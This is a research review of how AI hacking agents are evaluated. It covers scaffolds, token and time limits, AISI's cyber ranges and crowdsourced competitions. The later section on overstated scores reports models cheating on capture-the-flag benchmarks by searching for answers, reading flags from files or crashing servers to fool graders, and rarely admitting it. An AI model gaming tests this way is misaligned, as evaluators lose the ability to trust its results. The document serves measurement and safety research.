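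A model that never fails has no measurable time horizon. To find one, an evaluator plots success against the length of the task and fits a falling curve, usually a logistic one:

p(h) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b(log₂h − m)))

Here h is the human time for the task, m is the value of log₂h at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success declines as h increases. The 80% horizon is the h at which p(h) is 0.8. If the model solves even the longest tasks on every attempt, the results don't determine m, because a curve that starts to fall at 20 hours fits them about as well as one that starts to fall at 2,000 hours. The cap makes some attempts fail, and AISI can use those failures to fit the curve.

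AISI later partly worked around this with a fitting method that penalises extreme curves. Using this method, AISI estimates that the best models' 80% horizon is roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The 14-hour estimate exceeds the suite's longest task in May, which was 12 hours, so it probably depends more on the shape of the curve than on tasks of that length.

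In both cases, 20 times as many tokens made the horizon six or seven times as long. If agents failed long tasks only because they ran out of tokens, AISI's relation between tokens and human time would predict at least a 20-fold increase, so agents evidently also fail these tasks for other reasons.

The token limit also changes the apparent speed of progress, because newer models gain more from a high limit than older ones do. Among models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the doubling time were 4.7 months at the low limit, it would be about 2.9 months at the high one. A government that planned its defences around the published trend would be assuming the slower rate.

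### Zero Energy

Attacks on whole networks need the most tokens. No model that AISI tested has completed "The Last Ones", its 32-step range, with a limit below 30 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues ran five models on it with up to 100 million tokens, and three were still making progress at that limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, probably because the remaining steps were too hard for it. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had also levelled off, at an average that was high but below the full 32 steps.

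AISI's harder range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences. The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its Windows machines and accounts belong to three separately administered groups: corporate, management and research. Help Net Security lists protections such as a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on the machines that blocks attacks automatically. The agent starts on a machine with hacking tools and a network connection but no login details, and it has to recover the stored, scrambled password of the chief administrator account in the research group.

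Nobody had deliberately created a way to get that password, and AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would find one, according to Engadget. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had done so. "It was solved the first time we used it," AISI wrote, as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
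|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Mathur reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes out of twelve are strong evidence of a high success rate on this range, though the 95% confidence interval extends down to 74%.

AISI would have published a much lower score with a shorter time limit. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time over 12 runs was 15.4 hours, so at least six runs took that long or longer. If AISI had stopped every run after 12 hours, those six would have counted as failures and the model would have scored at most 50%. The fastest run, which cost about $50, took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so at least one would still have succeeded. With a 40-hour limit, GPT-6 Astra would have scored at most 5 out of 11.

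A token cap would have had a similar effect. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so the 50-million-token limit that seemed generous in March would have cut off at least half of its runs. At the median run's average speed, the 2.5 million tokens allowed in the time-horizon tests would have lasted about half an hour. The agents needed the time because they were doing research. According to AISI, quoted in Help Net Security, they formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

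Several features made the range easier to attack than AISI had intended or than a real company's network would be. The misconfigured router let the agents disguise their connections as internal ones and skip the outer machines. AISI had switched off a group of Windows protections because they work badly on simulated machines. One of these, Credential Guard, makes stored login secrets harder to steal. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, with no security team, cloud services or real users.

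AISI calls the result a floor partly because a better scaffold or a larger budget could improve on it. The success rate on this range is already close to its maximum, so any improvement would have to come as faster and cheaper runs or as success on harder networks. The floor applies only to the network AISI built. The same models might score lower if the router were repaired, Credential Guard were on and defenders were at work, but the 12 runs do not measure by how much. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre still thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices his agency commonly sees. In the next version, AISI plans to isolate the network more strongly and to start agents from two positions, one outside the network and one inside.

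## Experiments that change the scaffold around the same model

A different scaffold can change how an agent uses its tokens, while a larger token budget lets it do more of what it was already doing. To isolate the scaffold's effect, an experimenter has to run the same model on the same tasks with two scaffolds and allow each the same number of attempts. Many published comparisons don't do this. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026), a study of AI agents for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses), points out that papers introducing a new agent may also change the model, the tools, the choice of tasks or the budget. Readers then cannot tell which change improved the score.

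### Early corrections to published scores

Two cases from 2024 involve models that are now long out of date. In both, outsiders soon got far higher scores on a benchmark where models had done badly.

Meta published the benchmark CyberSecEval 2 in April 2024. In some of its tasks, a model received the source code of a small program and had to find an input that would exploit a memory error in it. The model had to reply with the input alone, without writing out its reasoning or running the program. Meta concluded that none of the models did very well and that they were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence in their present state.

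Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in software, ran the tasks with a scaffold called Naptime. The model had up to 16 steps in which it could reason at length, look up parts of the code, run scripts and watch the program in a debugger. Software checked each answer. The top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of a block of memory, and from 0.24 to 0.76 on "advanced memory corruption".

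These headline figures exaggerate the effect of the scaffold. The new scores allow 20 attempts, and the 0.24 must belong to a model that Glazunov and Brand did not rerun, since GPT-4 Turbo had scored only 0.16 in Meta's test. They also found that some memory-corruption tasks had an easy solution that nobody had intended. When they removed it, the best score was only 0.58, from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their detailed results for GPT-4 Turbo make it possible to separate the scaffold from the retries:

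| Setup with GPT-4 Turbo | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption (repaired tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.55 |

On buffer overflows, one attempt with Naptime scored more than three times as high as 20 attempts with Meta's prompt. On memory corruption, Naptime raised scores little in a single attempt and helped mainly when combined with retries. All the memory-corruption scores in the table were measured with a more sensitive crash detector that Glazunov and Brand added to the test.

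Small changes to the prompt also affected scores. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 on buffer overflows after 20 attempts with Naptime. It scored up to 0.72 when the prompt included one more sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability. Glazunov and Brand still thought such tools needed substantial progress before they could affect security researchers' daily work. A benchmark task always contains a bug, whereas much of real research is finding the right place to look.

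The other case concerns InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 capture-the-flag tasks from a competition for high-school students. Google DeepMind had reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 tasks, and the benchmark's creators had reported that GPT-4 solved 40 of 100. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research then solved 81 of the 85 tasks they considered usable (*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, 2024). Their simple agent alternated between reasoning and acting, made a plan, kept a record of everything it had done and had common hacking tools installed.

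The 95% and DeepMind's 29% come from different models and selections of tasks, so GPT-4o's results allow a fairer comparison. GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks in one attempt and 43 in ten with a scaffold close to the original, which kept only the last five actions and cut off long output. With Palisade's scaffold, it solved 79 in five attempts. Changing the scaffold therefore added 36 solved tasks with half as many attempts, although each attempt could also run longer.

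Several features contributed to the gain. When Turtayev and colleagues removed features from their best version one at a time, it solved three fewer tasks without the extra software, three fewer without the planning step and four fewer with shorter runs. The largest drop among these changes, eight tasks, came from removing a feature that made the model write its commands in a strict format.

The agent sometimes guessed a flag from a different task, which suggests that the model had seen some answers in training. Turtayev and colleagues could not determine how much this mattered. But memorised answers would help GPT-4o under either scaffold, so memorisation explains the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini better than the gap between scaffolds.

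### Compute-equivalent gain

The claim that elicitation can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute goes back to a survey from before both cases. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted to compare techniques that researchers had tested on different benchmarks. They converted each improvement into a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*:

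CEG = C′ ÷ C

C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute needed to train a model that does equally well without the technique. If every tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points to a benchmark score and a new scaffold adds 10 points, the compute-equivalent gain, C′/C, is 10^(10/15), or about 4.6.

Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20. In one case, a scaffold that searched through many possible solutions let GPT-3.5 outscore GPT-4 on programming problems. GPT-4 had probably taken about ten times as much computing power to train, so Davidson and colleagues put the gain above 10. However, running the scaffold took about 80 times as much computing power per problem.

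An evaluator can learn little about hacking from the figure of 5 to 20. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any individual estimate. They derived one gain, of about 400, from a trend through only two models. The benchmarks in their summary covered subjects such as mathematics, factual questions and programming, and none was a cyber benchmark. Calculating the gain for a hacking scaffold would require results on the same cyber tasks from a series of models that differ mainly in training compute.

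For many agents the gain cannot be calculated, because the bare model cannot do the task. More training does not enable a model to attack a server that no software connects it to. Davidson and colleagues still concluded from the survey that, since people can improve a model cheaply after its release, developers might apply protective measures at a level of ability somewhat below the one they consider dangerous.

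### Improving and retraining an agent for $36

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how far someone could improve an agent without expert help or a stronger model. They set a budget of eight hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, and put the cost at less than $36. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model, in an existing scaffold for CTF tasks. They tested the agent on 36 tasks from InterCode-CTF and made another 54 available for practice. The agent solved 58% of the test tasks on average in a single attempt of up to 20 rounds.

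The researchers, most of them at Princeton University, then used the budget in five ways. They gave the agent more attempts, or more rounds in each attempt. They let the model rewrite its prompt after a failure, redesign its way of working on the practice tasks, or learn from its own successful runs. Rewriting the prompt worked best. After each failed run, the model noted what to stop doing and what to try instead, and the next run began with that advice. This method solved more tasks than plain repetition, even though the budget allowed at most 15 attempts instead of 33.

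The best result was above 81%, compared with a baseline of 58%. That is a relative gain of more than 40%, or at least eight more tasks solved. Part of the gain comes from counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, while the baseline allowed only one attempt. The comparison with plain repetition is therefore better evidence that learning from failure helped.

Wei and colleagues call a target stateful if an attacker cannot start again, for example because a login page locks the account after several wrong passwords. Only the success rate of a single attempt matters against such targets. Allowing the agent more rounds raised that rate up to a limit of 40 rounds, but not beyond that. The agent often got stuck repeating the same command. An attacker who wants a higher success rate has to improve the agent beforehand, on a copy of the target or on similar tasks.

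Retraining is one way to do this. Wei and colleagues ran the agent once on the 54 practice tasks, kept the 33 successful runs and trained the model on them. The retrained model did better on the 36 test tasks at every number of attempts they tried. The procedure, including the final test, took 7.1 hours of chip time, or about $32 at the same price. Training twice as long made the model's attempts more alike, so it gained less from repeated attempts.

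The practice and test tasks came from the same school competition, so the experiment does not show that retraining would help against an unfamiliar kind of target. But retraining costs so little that many people could try it on an open-weight model. For closed models, only the developer can decide whether to allow it. A retrained copy counts towards the best field result, F, because further training is a form of elicitation, but anyone reporting such a result should mention the retraining.

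Evaluators at the time tried few of these options. According to Wei and colleagues, OpenAI allowed 12 attempts per task when it tested o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic allowed 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The UK and US government institutes also varied the number of rounds in their joint test of o1. None of them let the agent revise its prompt or way of working, or retrained the model on its own successes. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators at least increase the number of attempts and rounds until the score levels off, and publish evidence that it has.

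### Attacks on whole networks

School competition tasks are short, but *Incalmo* (2025) tests scaffolds on 40 simulated networks in which an attacker has to move through several machines to reach critical data. Leading models using the best existing techniques were largely unable to do this on their own. With the paper's scaffold, also called Incalmo, agents reached the critical data in 37 of the 40 networks. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model use. The comparison with the strongest alternative scaffold used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, with both scaffolds.

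With Incalmo, the model chooses broad steps and ordinary software works out the detailed commands. This division of work mattered more than model size. Even with Claude Haiku 3.5, a much smaller model, the agent succeeded in most of the networks.

These attacks therefore worked partly because people had built their knowledge of networks into the software. Testing the software with a simple fixed rule choosing the steps would show how far it gets without a language model. The same team built Incalmo and the 40 networks, so Incalmo may suit those networks better than others. Still, attackers can also use expert software, and defenders have to deal with the model and the software together. AISI's simple scaffold leaves all the detailed work to the model, so AISI's cyber range scores do not include what such software could add.

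*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes a trial on a live university network. Stanford researchers wrote a scaffold called ARTEMIS and compared it with human penetration testers on the same systems. ARTEMIS did well against the professionals and cost much less. The participants had up to 10 hours of active work within four days, while most commercial tests last one to two weeks. The university's IT staff knew about the trial and allowed suspicious actions that they would normally have stopped.

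The trial had too few participants for a meaningful statistical test of the difference. The researchers also left a systematic comparison of scaffolds and models for later work, so the trial shows how a complete agent performed but not how much the scaffold contributed. They have published ARTEMIS, so others, including evaluators, can use it instead of writing something similar.

### A scaffold that revises itself

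Wei and colleagues had the model change its prompt or its way of working. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) let the model revise almost the whole scaffold while it worked on a target. After a failed run, the model summarises what happened, diagnoses the causes and produces several altered versions of its scaffold. The next set of versions is based on the more promising ones. The search ends when a version solves the target or after 16 runs.

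As a control, Fan and colleagues ran the unchanged starting agent 16 times on every target. They used four models (Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B) and three benchmarks: 200 CTF tasks from university-level competitions, 33 penetration-testing scenarios and 40 real software vulnerabilities. The agent attempted the 40 vulnerabilities both with and without a description of the flaw. The table gives averages over the four models.

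| Tasks | Starting agent, 1 run | Starting agent, 16 runs | CyberEvolver, up to 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF tasks | 19% | 26% | 38% |
| Penetration-testing scenarios | 32% | 45% | 66% |
| Vulnerabilities, without description | 15% | 17% | 31% |
| Vulnerabilities, with description | 19% | 31% | 38% |

CyberEvolver beat 16 runs of its starting agent in every combination of model and benchmark, by 5 to 39 percentage points and by 13.6 on average. It also used 17.5% fewer tokens. Increasing the starting agent's runs from four to 16 added only 1.4 points on average, which suggests that the agent kept failing for the same reasons. Vulnerabilities with a description were a partial exception, because repeating runs added more there than revising the agent did.

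The comparison with agents that people had designed for these benchmarks is less fair. CyberEvolver beat the better of two such agents in all 16 combinations, by 14 points on average, but the human-designed agents had only four attempts at each target. Fan and colleagues argue that 12 more attempts would have helped little, because fixed scaffolds level off after about four. Their own starting agent did level off on most tasks, but on the vulnerabilities with a description it gained up to 5.4 points between the fourth run and the sixteenth.

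Letting an agent learn from its failures does not always help. Fan and colleagues also tested ACE, a method in which the model keeps written notes about a target but does not change its own software. With Kimi-K2.5 and 16 attempts, ACE solved 43% of the CTF tasks, slightly more than the 40% solved by plain repetition. On the penetration-testing scenarios, it scored 55%, lower than repetition's 61%. After 640 evaluations, HGM, which rewrites the code of programming agents, had solved 25% of the vulnerabilities given without a description. CyberEvolver solved 37.5% of them within 16 runs.

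Fan and colleagues tested only simulated targets, where a failed early version alerts no defenders. They also did not examine whether a scaffold that had adapted to one target would work better on the next.

### Competitions as a test of decentralised search

In each of these experiments, one team chose which improvements to try. In an open competition, several teams work separately, which is closer to what happens after a release. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports on two CTF competitions in March 2025 in which autonomous agents competed with human teams. The first, AI vs. Humans, had 403 registered teams and a prize pool of $7,500. The second, Cyber Apocalypse, had 8,129 teams and a wider range of tasks.

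| Agent | AI vs. Humans (20 tasks) | Cyber Apocalypse (62 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 |
| Palisade, with Claude Code | 19 | 5 |
| FCT | 19 | – |
| Imperturbable | 19 | – |
| Cyagent | 18 | – |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | – |
| Palisade, React&Plan | 14 | 2 |
| Palisade, with Aider | – | 3 |

The organisers set the difficulty of the first event so that their own agent, React&Plan, would solve about half the tasks. It solved 14 of the 20, and most of the outside agents solved 18 or 19. The best agent came 20th overall, within the top 5% of registered teams. But the tasks were too easy to separate the stronger agents, so the best result was no better than the median. One developer spent 17 hours designing an agent that solved 19, while the team behind CAI spent about 500 hours on theirs. Palisade also solved 19 with Claude Code, a general programming agent from Anthropic, and a suitable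 prompt.

In the second event, the best agent, CAI, solved 20 tasks, which put it in about the top tenth of all registered teams. The median agent solved four. Petrov and Volkov attribute the poor results of Palisade's agents to scaffolds that could not interact with external machines, which about two thirds of the tasks required. That can't be the whole explanation, because the most successful of Palisade's agents solved at most five of the roughly 20 tasks that did not require it. Someone who had tested only Palisade's three agents would have badly underestimated what AI could do in that competition.

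These results do not measure the gap for any single model, because the teams could choose their own models. They also involve few agents, with only four in the second event, three of them from the organisers. The prize also paid for little of the work, most of which people had other reasons to do. If CAI's team had won the entire $7,500, it would have earned $15 an hour for its 500 hours.

Some capable developers may not have entered the competition. Petrov and Volkov invited nine startups that build offensive AI, and none accepted, though another entered without an invitation. They suspect that such companies already have customers or prove themselves in other ways, such as through programmes that pay for newly found flaws. Criminals would have even less reason to enter. The best result in a public competition may therefore be worse than the best result in private use.

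DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, used the competition format for defence in its AI Cyber Challenge. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (2025) reports that the AI systems in that contest found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software, including the Linux kernel and the database SQLite. The systems repaired 11 of them without human help. The total combines results from different systems, so it can't be used to compare the best team with a typical one, or two scaffolds around the same model. The contest does show that competitions can produce results on widely used software as well as on invented puzzles.

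*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, concludes that models with scaffolds built by third parties have exceeded the results of pre-release tests. One of the works it cites is XBOW's account of its own hacking agent, which is weaker evidence than an independent comparison because the company chooses what to publish and profits from a good result. The work of Project Zero and Palisade is better evidence in one respect, because both groups published results for the same model with an old and a new scaffold. But the scores they improved on came from public benchmarks, and neither group showed that a developer's own pre-release test had underestimated the model.

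### Whether stronger models need less scaffolding

If better models can plan, remember and correct themselves without special software, an evaluator's simple scaffold should perform closer to the best one over time. Some results fit this. EnIGMA, an earlier agent with specialised interactive tools, had solved 72 of 100 tasks on InterCode-CTF, and Palisade's plain agent did better. Palisade also tried a more complex design that explored several lines of attack in parallel, and it did no better than the plain one.

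The results from CyberEvolver's benchmarks are more mixed. When each agent had four attempts, its deliberately minimal starting agent beat both purpose-built agents in 5 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, mostly on the penetration-testing scenarios. In the other 11, at least one purpose-built agent was ahead. Purpose-built software still helped on many tasks, but it can also make an agent worse.

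Stronger models also appear to make better use of a complex scaffold. On the buffer overflow tasks, Naptime barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 0.19 with Meta's prompt and 0.21 with Naptime after 20 attempts, while GPT-4 Turbo went from 0.20 to 1.00. Glazunov and Brand explain that smaller models struggle to use several tools correctly in a row. Davidson and colleagues likewise found that many techniques become effective only once a model is large enough.

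Incalmo's software let a small model do work that larger models could not do without it. This finding contrasts with Naptime's, but the two are compatible because Naptime gives the model more tools to operate, whereas Incalmo takes detailed work away from it. Scaffolds like Incalmo should matter less as models learn to do that work themselves.

Kimi-K2.5, the strongest of the four models in the CyberEvolver experiment, gained about as much from scaffold revision as the others did. It had the highest single-run score on every benchmark. Revising the scaffold raised its score by an average of 13.1 points over 16 runs of the starting agent, compared with 13.7 points for the other three models. On the penetration-testing scenarios, a weaker model with a revised scaffold outperformed Kimi-K2.5 without one. Qwen3-235B solved 64% of them with CyberEvolver, while Kimi-K2.5 solved 61% in 16 runs of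 the starting agent.

A falling gain can also mean that the tasks have become too easy. Suppose a scaffold raises an older model's score from 20% to 60% and a newer model's from 90% to 97%. The gain shrinks from 40 points to 7, even though the scaffold eliminates half of the older model's failures and 70% of the newer one's. To find out whether scaffolds are losing their value, an evaluator needs tasks that the newer model often fails with a plain scaffold. Zero Energy no longer works for this with the two Astra models, which succeeded in every completed run.

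More recent studies have better controls but cover only part of the question. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) compares several scaffolds on one model with the same time limits. The model was deliberately chosen for its middling ability, and the best scaffold for it may not be the best for a stronger model. *Baselines Before Architecture* compares general programming agents with purpose-built systems on 104 web-hacking tasks, using the same model for both. Even if the programming agents did equally well there, purpose-built systems could still be useful in attacks on whole networks, which involve several machines and defenders who adapt.

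The models in the CyberEvolver experiment are older than GPT-6 Astra, and most of the other comparisons used models from 2025 or earlier. To test directly whether the performance gap between plain and elaborate scaffolds is shrinking, evaluators could run each new model on a set of difficult tasks with one unchanging scaffold of each kind. Evaluators like AISI already keep a simple scaffold constant, so adding an elaborate one would roughly double the number of runs.

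## Ways in which test scores overstate performance on real systems

A model can also do worse outside the laboratory than its test score suggests. If some passes were not genuine, the evaluator's estimate, E, is too high, and the gap G can be negative even when outside users are as skilled as the evaluator. The test tasks may also be easier than real targets, in which case the score overstates how well the model would attack real networks. This difference does not affect G, because G compares results on the same tasks.

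### Passes obtained by cheating

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson et al., 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty capture-the-flag tasks from Cybench, a public benchmark built from past hacking competitions. The agents had web search tools. Each model attempted each task once under each of three sets of instructions. The baseline instructions did not mention cheating. The standard ones told the model to solve the task legitimately and not to look for the answer. The severe ones listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

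The researchers used a language model, a pattern-matching program and a human reviewer to check the records of all 1,518 runs. They counted it as cheating if an agent searched for a published solution or looked for the flag in the test system's files. They allowed agents to read about general techniques. They left out 23 runs in which one model mostly stopped without doing anything.

| Instructions | Runs | Passes | Clean passes | Pass rate | Clean rate |
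|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 506 | 210 | 132 | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Standard | 483 | 204 | 174 | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Severe | 506 | 185 | 174 | 36.6% | 34.4% |

Under the baseline instructions, 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models tried to cheat at least once. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks, but only two without cheating.

The clean rate of 26.1%, though, understates the models' ability, because it excludes every pass in which the agent searched for the task by name, even if the search found nothing useful. A model that copied an answer might also have been able to work it out. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 8 tasks cleanly under the baseline instructions and 20 under the standard ones. For the 21 models with usable runs under both, cheated passes fell from 75 to 30 while total passes hardly changed (205 and 204). Much of the cheating therefore seems to have saved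 effort on tasks the models could solve anyway. With one run per task, a difference of up to four tasks for any single model may be chance.

The choice of estimate can reverse the sign of the gap. Suppose, for simplicity, that these averages belonged to one model, and that an outside team later reached 35% on the same tasks without cheating:

- 35 − 41.5 = −6.5 points, against the uncorrected pass rate
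- 35 − 26.1 = +8.9 points, against the clean rate under the baseline instructions
- 35 − 36.0 = −1.0 point, against the clean rate under the standard instructions

The last comparison is the fairest if the outside team also told its agent not to look up answers. The team's runs also need an audit, because if 37.1% of its passes involved cheating, its rate of clean passes would be only 22%.

### Why earlier audits found less

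Hamin and Edelman of CAISI searched CAISI's old test records in 2025 and found that models had succeeded by cheating in 0.3% of its Cybench runs. CAISI lists four cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. Kouremetis and colleagues cite an April 2026 audit by Stein, Brown and colleagues that found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%.

These percentages have different denominators. CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all runs, including failures. On that basis, Dreadnode's baseline figure is 78 of 506, or 15%, which is still about fifty times higher. Part of the difference probably comes from the models, since CAISI's records included many older ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Dreadnode's agents also had dedicated search tools, while CAISI found agents fetching walkthroughs with ordinary programming tools. Finally, Dreadnode counted any search that named the competition or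 the task, while the April audit counted only confirmed use of a solution or tampering with the tests.

Kouremetis and colleagues say the difference also arises because they counted failed attempts to cheat. That affects a separate figure, the 33% of baseline runs in which a model tried to cheat, but it can't explain the 37.1%, which covers only passes. Measuring how much of the difference comes from definitions would require applying both methods to the same records.

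In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that all five models it examined tried to cheat on cyber tasks. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates of attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts. But AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and to its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated its scores. It would therefore be wrong to reduce AISI's scores by the proportion Dreadnode found.

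Scores from developers are less certain. Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed published reports from the seven developers in their study. Four had evaluated cyber abilities, and none of the four reported checking those results for cheating. Anthropic had called Cybench "saturated" after Claude Opus 4.6 scored close to 100%. In Dreadnode's baseline runs, the same model passed 20 of the 23 tasks but cheated on five of those 20.

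Evaluators can't rely on a model to report its own cheating. In AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was not much help either, since Claude Opus 4.7 wrote none for 87% of its cheating actions, according to The Decoder.

### Leaked solutions and private vulnerabilities

A model may have memorised the solution to a public task in training, or it may find the solution during the test. Cutting off internet access prevents only some of these lookups. CAISI discovered that agents had found one Cybench flag in a configuration file left accessible to them.

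An automatic grader can also record a success when the model hasn't done what the task was meant to test. CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench tests whether an agent can exploit a known flaw in a server. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to craft a request that would send the server into an endless loop. Instead, it sent random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader recorded a success. This result isn't evidence that the model could exploit the flaw, though it might be enough for an attacker who only wanted to take the server offline. Such shortcuts produced a success in at least 4.8% of runs.

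Whether looking something up is cheating depends on the situation the task represents. Criminals may search for a published exploit for an old flaw, and a test that forbids this could underestimate them. But they won't find a walkthrough for a particular company's network, so a model that reads a walkthrough of the task during a test gets help that an attacker would lack.

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk et al., 2026) avoided leaked solutions by using software flaws that were not public. The researchers built five test environments, four around flaws they had investigated themselves and one around a protocol variant they constructed. Some of the flaws were still unrepaired, and the researchers had reported them only privately. Seven combinations of model and scaffold had up to three hours per task to write an exploit or a repair. Fixed grading programs scored the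 results and gave partial credit.

The average attack score ranged from 0.19 to 0.60 across environments. On 209 publicly disclosed flaws, three other combinations succeeded in 77% to 96% of their attacks. The difference looks like the effect of leaked solutions, but the study can't establish that because the models, flaws and scoring rules all differed, and on the disclosed flaws the agents also received diagnostic information about the crash. A direct test would give the same model the same flaw before and after the flaw is published.

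Heldt and colleagues also found that testing with a single exploit can overstate how well a model defends. In 92 of 524 test intervals (18%), a defending agent had stopped the original exploit but another one still worked. The intervals are not independent, because they come from continuing sessions, and in some the agent was still working. Still, an evaluator who tried only the original exploit would have counted all 92 as successful defences.

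### Missing defenders

A high score on an undefended test network can overstate how well an agent would do against a defended one, even if the agent never cheats. Suppose AISI's 32-step range "The Last Ones" had defenders, and each step had a 3% chance of alerting someone who then removed the intruder. The agent's chance of completing all 32 steps unnoticed would be 0.97³², or about 38%, so a success rate of 30% would fall to 11%. If the chance of an alert were 10% per step, the success rate would fall to 1%.

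These chances are invented, and counting alarms on an undefended range would not provide real ones, because an agent there loses nothing by being noisy. If the evaluator told it to avoid detection, it might set off fewer alarms but need more time and tokens. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra did about half as well on short evasion tasks as on short network attacks, which suggests that stealth is the harder skill.

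The calculation also assumes that defenders act at once, but many don't. Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARENA* that the median time to contain a breach is still several days. An agent that needs 15 hours, as GPT-6.2 Astra typically did on Zero Energy, could finish long before a slow organisation reacted. An undefended range is therefore a fair model of a company where nobody reads the alerts over the weekend, though a poor model of a bank with staff on duty all night.

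### Transfer between environments

Success on one network may not carry over to another, even if both have the same weakness. Barbieri and colleagues tested this for defending agents by recording the same simulated ransomware attack, which had five malicious stages, in three log formats. Two agents detected all five stages in every format. However, the third format put information about a program and its network connection in separate rows, and one agent could no longer tell which program was responsible for two of the stages. Its score for correct attribution fell from 1.00 to 0.60. The other agent joined the rows and kept its score.

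Both agents were programs with fixed rules, and a language model may cope better with an unfamiliar format. The experiment provides no direct evidence about attackers. It does show how an evaluator can miss this kind of failure, because the detection score was perfect throughout.

There is evidence that hacking ability can carry over from benchmarks to real software. In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 1,507 known vulnerabilities in 188 software projects, and their work with it led to the discovery of 34 previously unknown ones. A count of discoveries doesn't give a success rate, but memorised solutions can't explain the discovery of flaws that nobody had found.

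### Real systems without planted bugs

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark that uses phones, routers, databases and other real systems with their normal protections. Irregular plants no vulnerabilities and does not tell the model where to look. Each challenge specifies the system, the goal and the agent's starting position, tools and budget. The goal might be to read the contacts on a phone starting from its browser, or to take over a computer by getting it to open a web page. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden string that it can reach only by achieving the goal.

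When Irregular uses a real system as a challenge, it does not know how hard the challenge is. The builder of an ordinary task knows the planted route and can judge how hard it is to follow. On a real phone there may be no usable route, so a failure could mean that the model is too weak or that nobody could have succeeded. Irregular estimates the difficulty beforehand from features such as the programming language, the strength of the protections and how closely experts have already examined the code. It sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite, and later compares these estimates with the models' results.

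Failed attempts can still provide information. For example, Irregular installs an app with a unique name on a phone, where the browser should not be able to see it. If the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past one of the browser's protections, even if it never reaches its goal.

Difficulty also changes over time. Once someone publishes a flaw, a challenge that required discovering it requires only a known exploit, and an update can close that route of attack altogether. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the benchmark and at the same time. Changing difficulty also makes the gap harder to calculate. If an outside team solves a challenge in September that a model failed in June, the team may have a better scaffold, or someone may have published the flaw in July.

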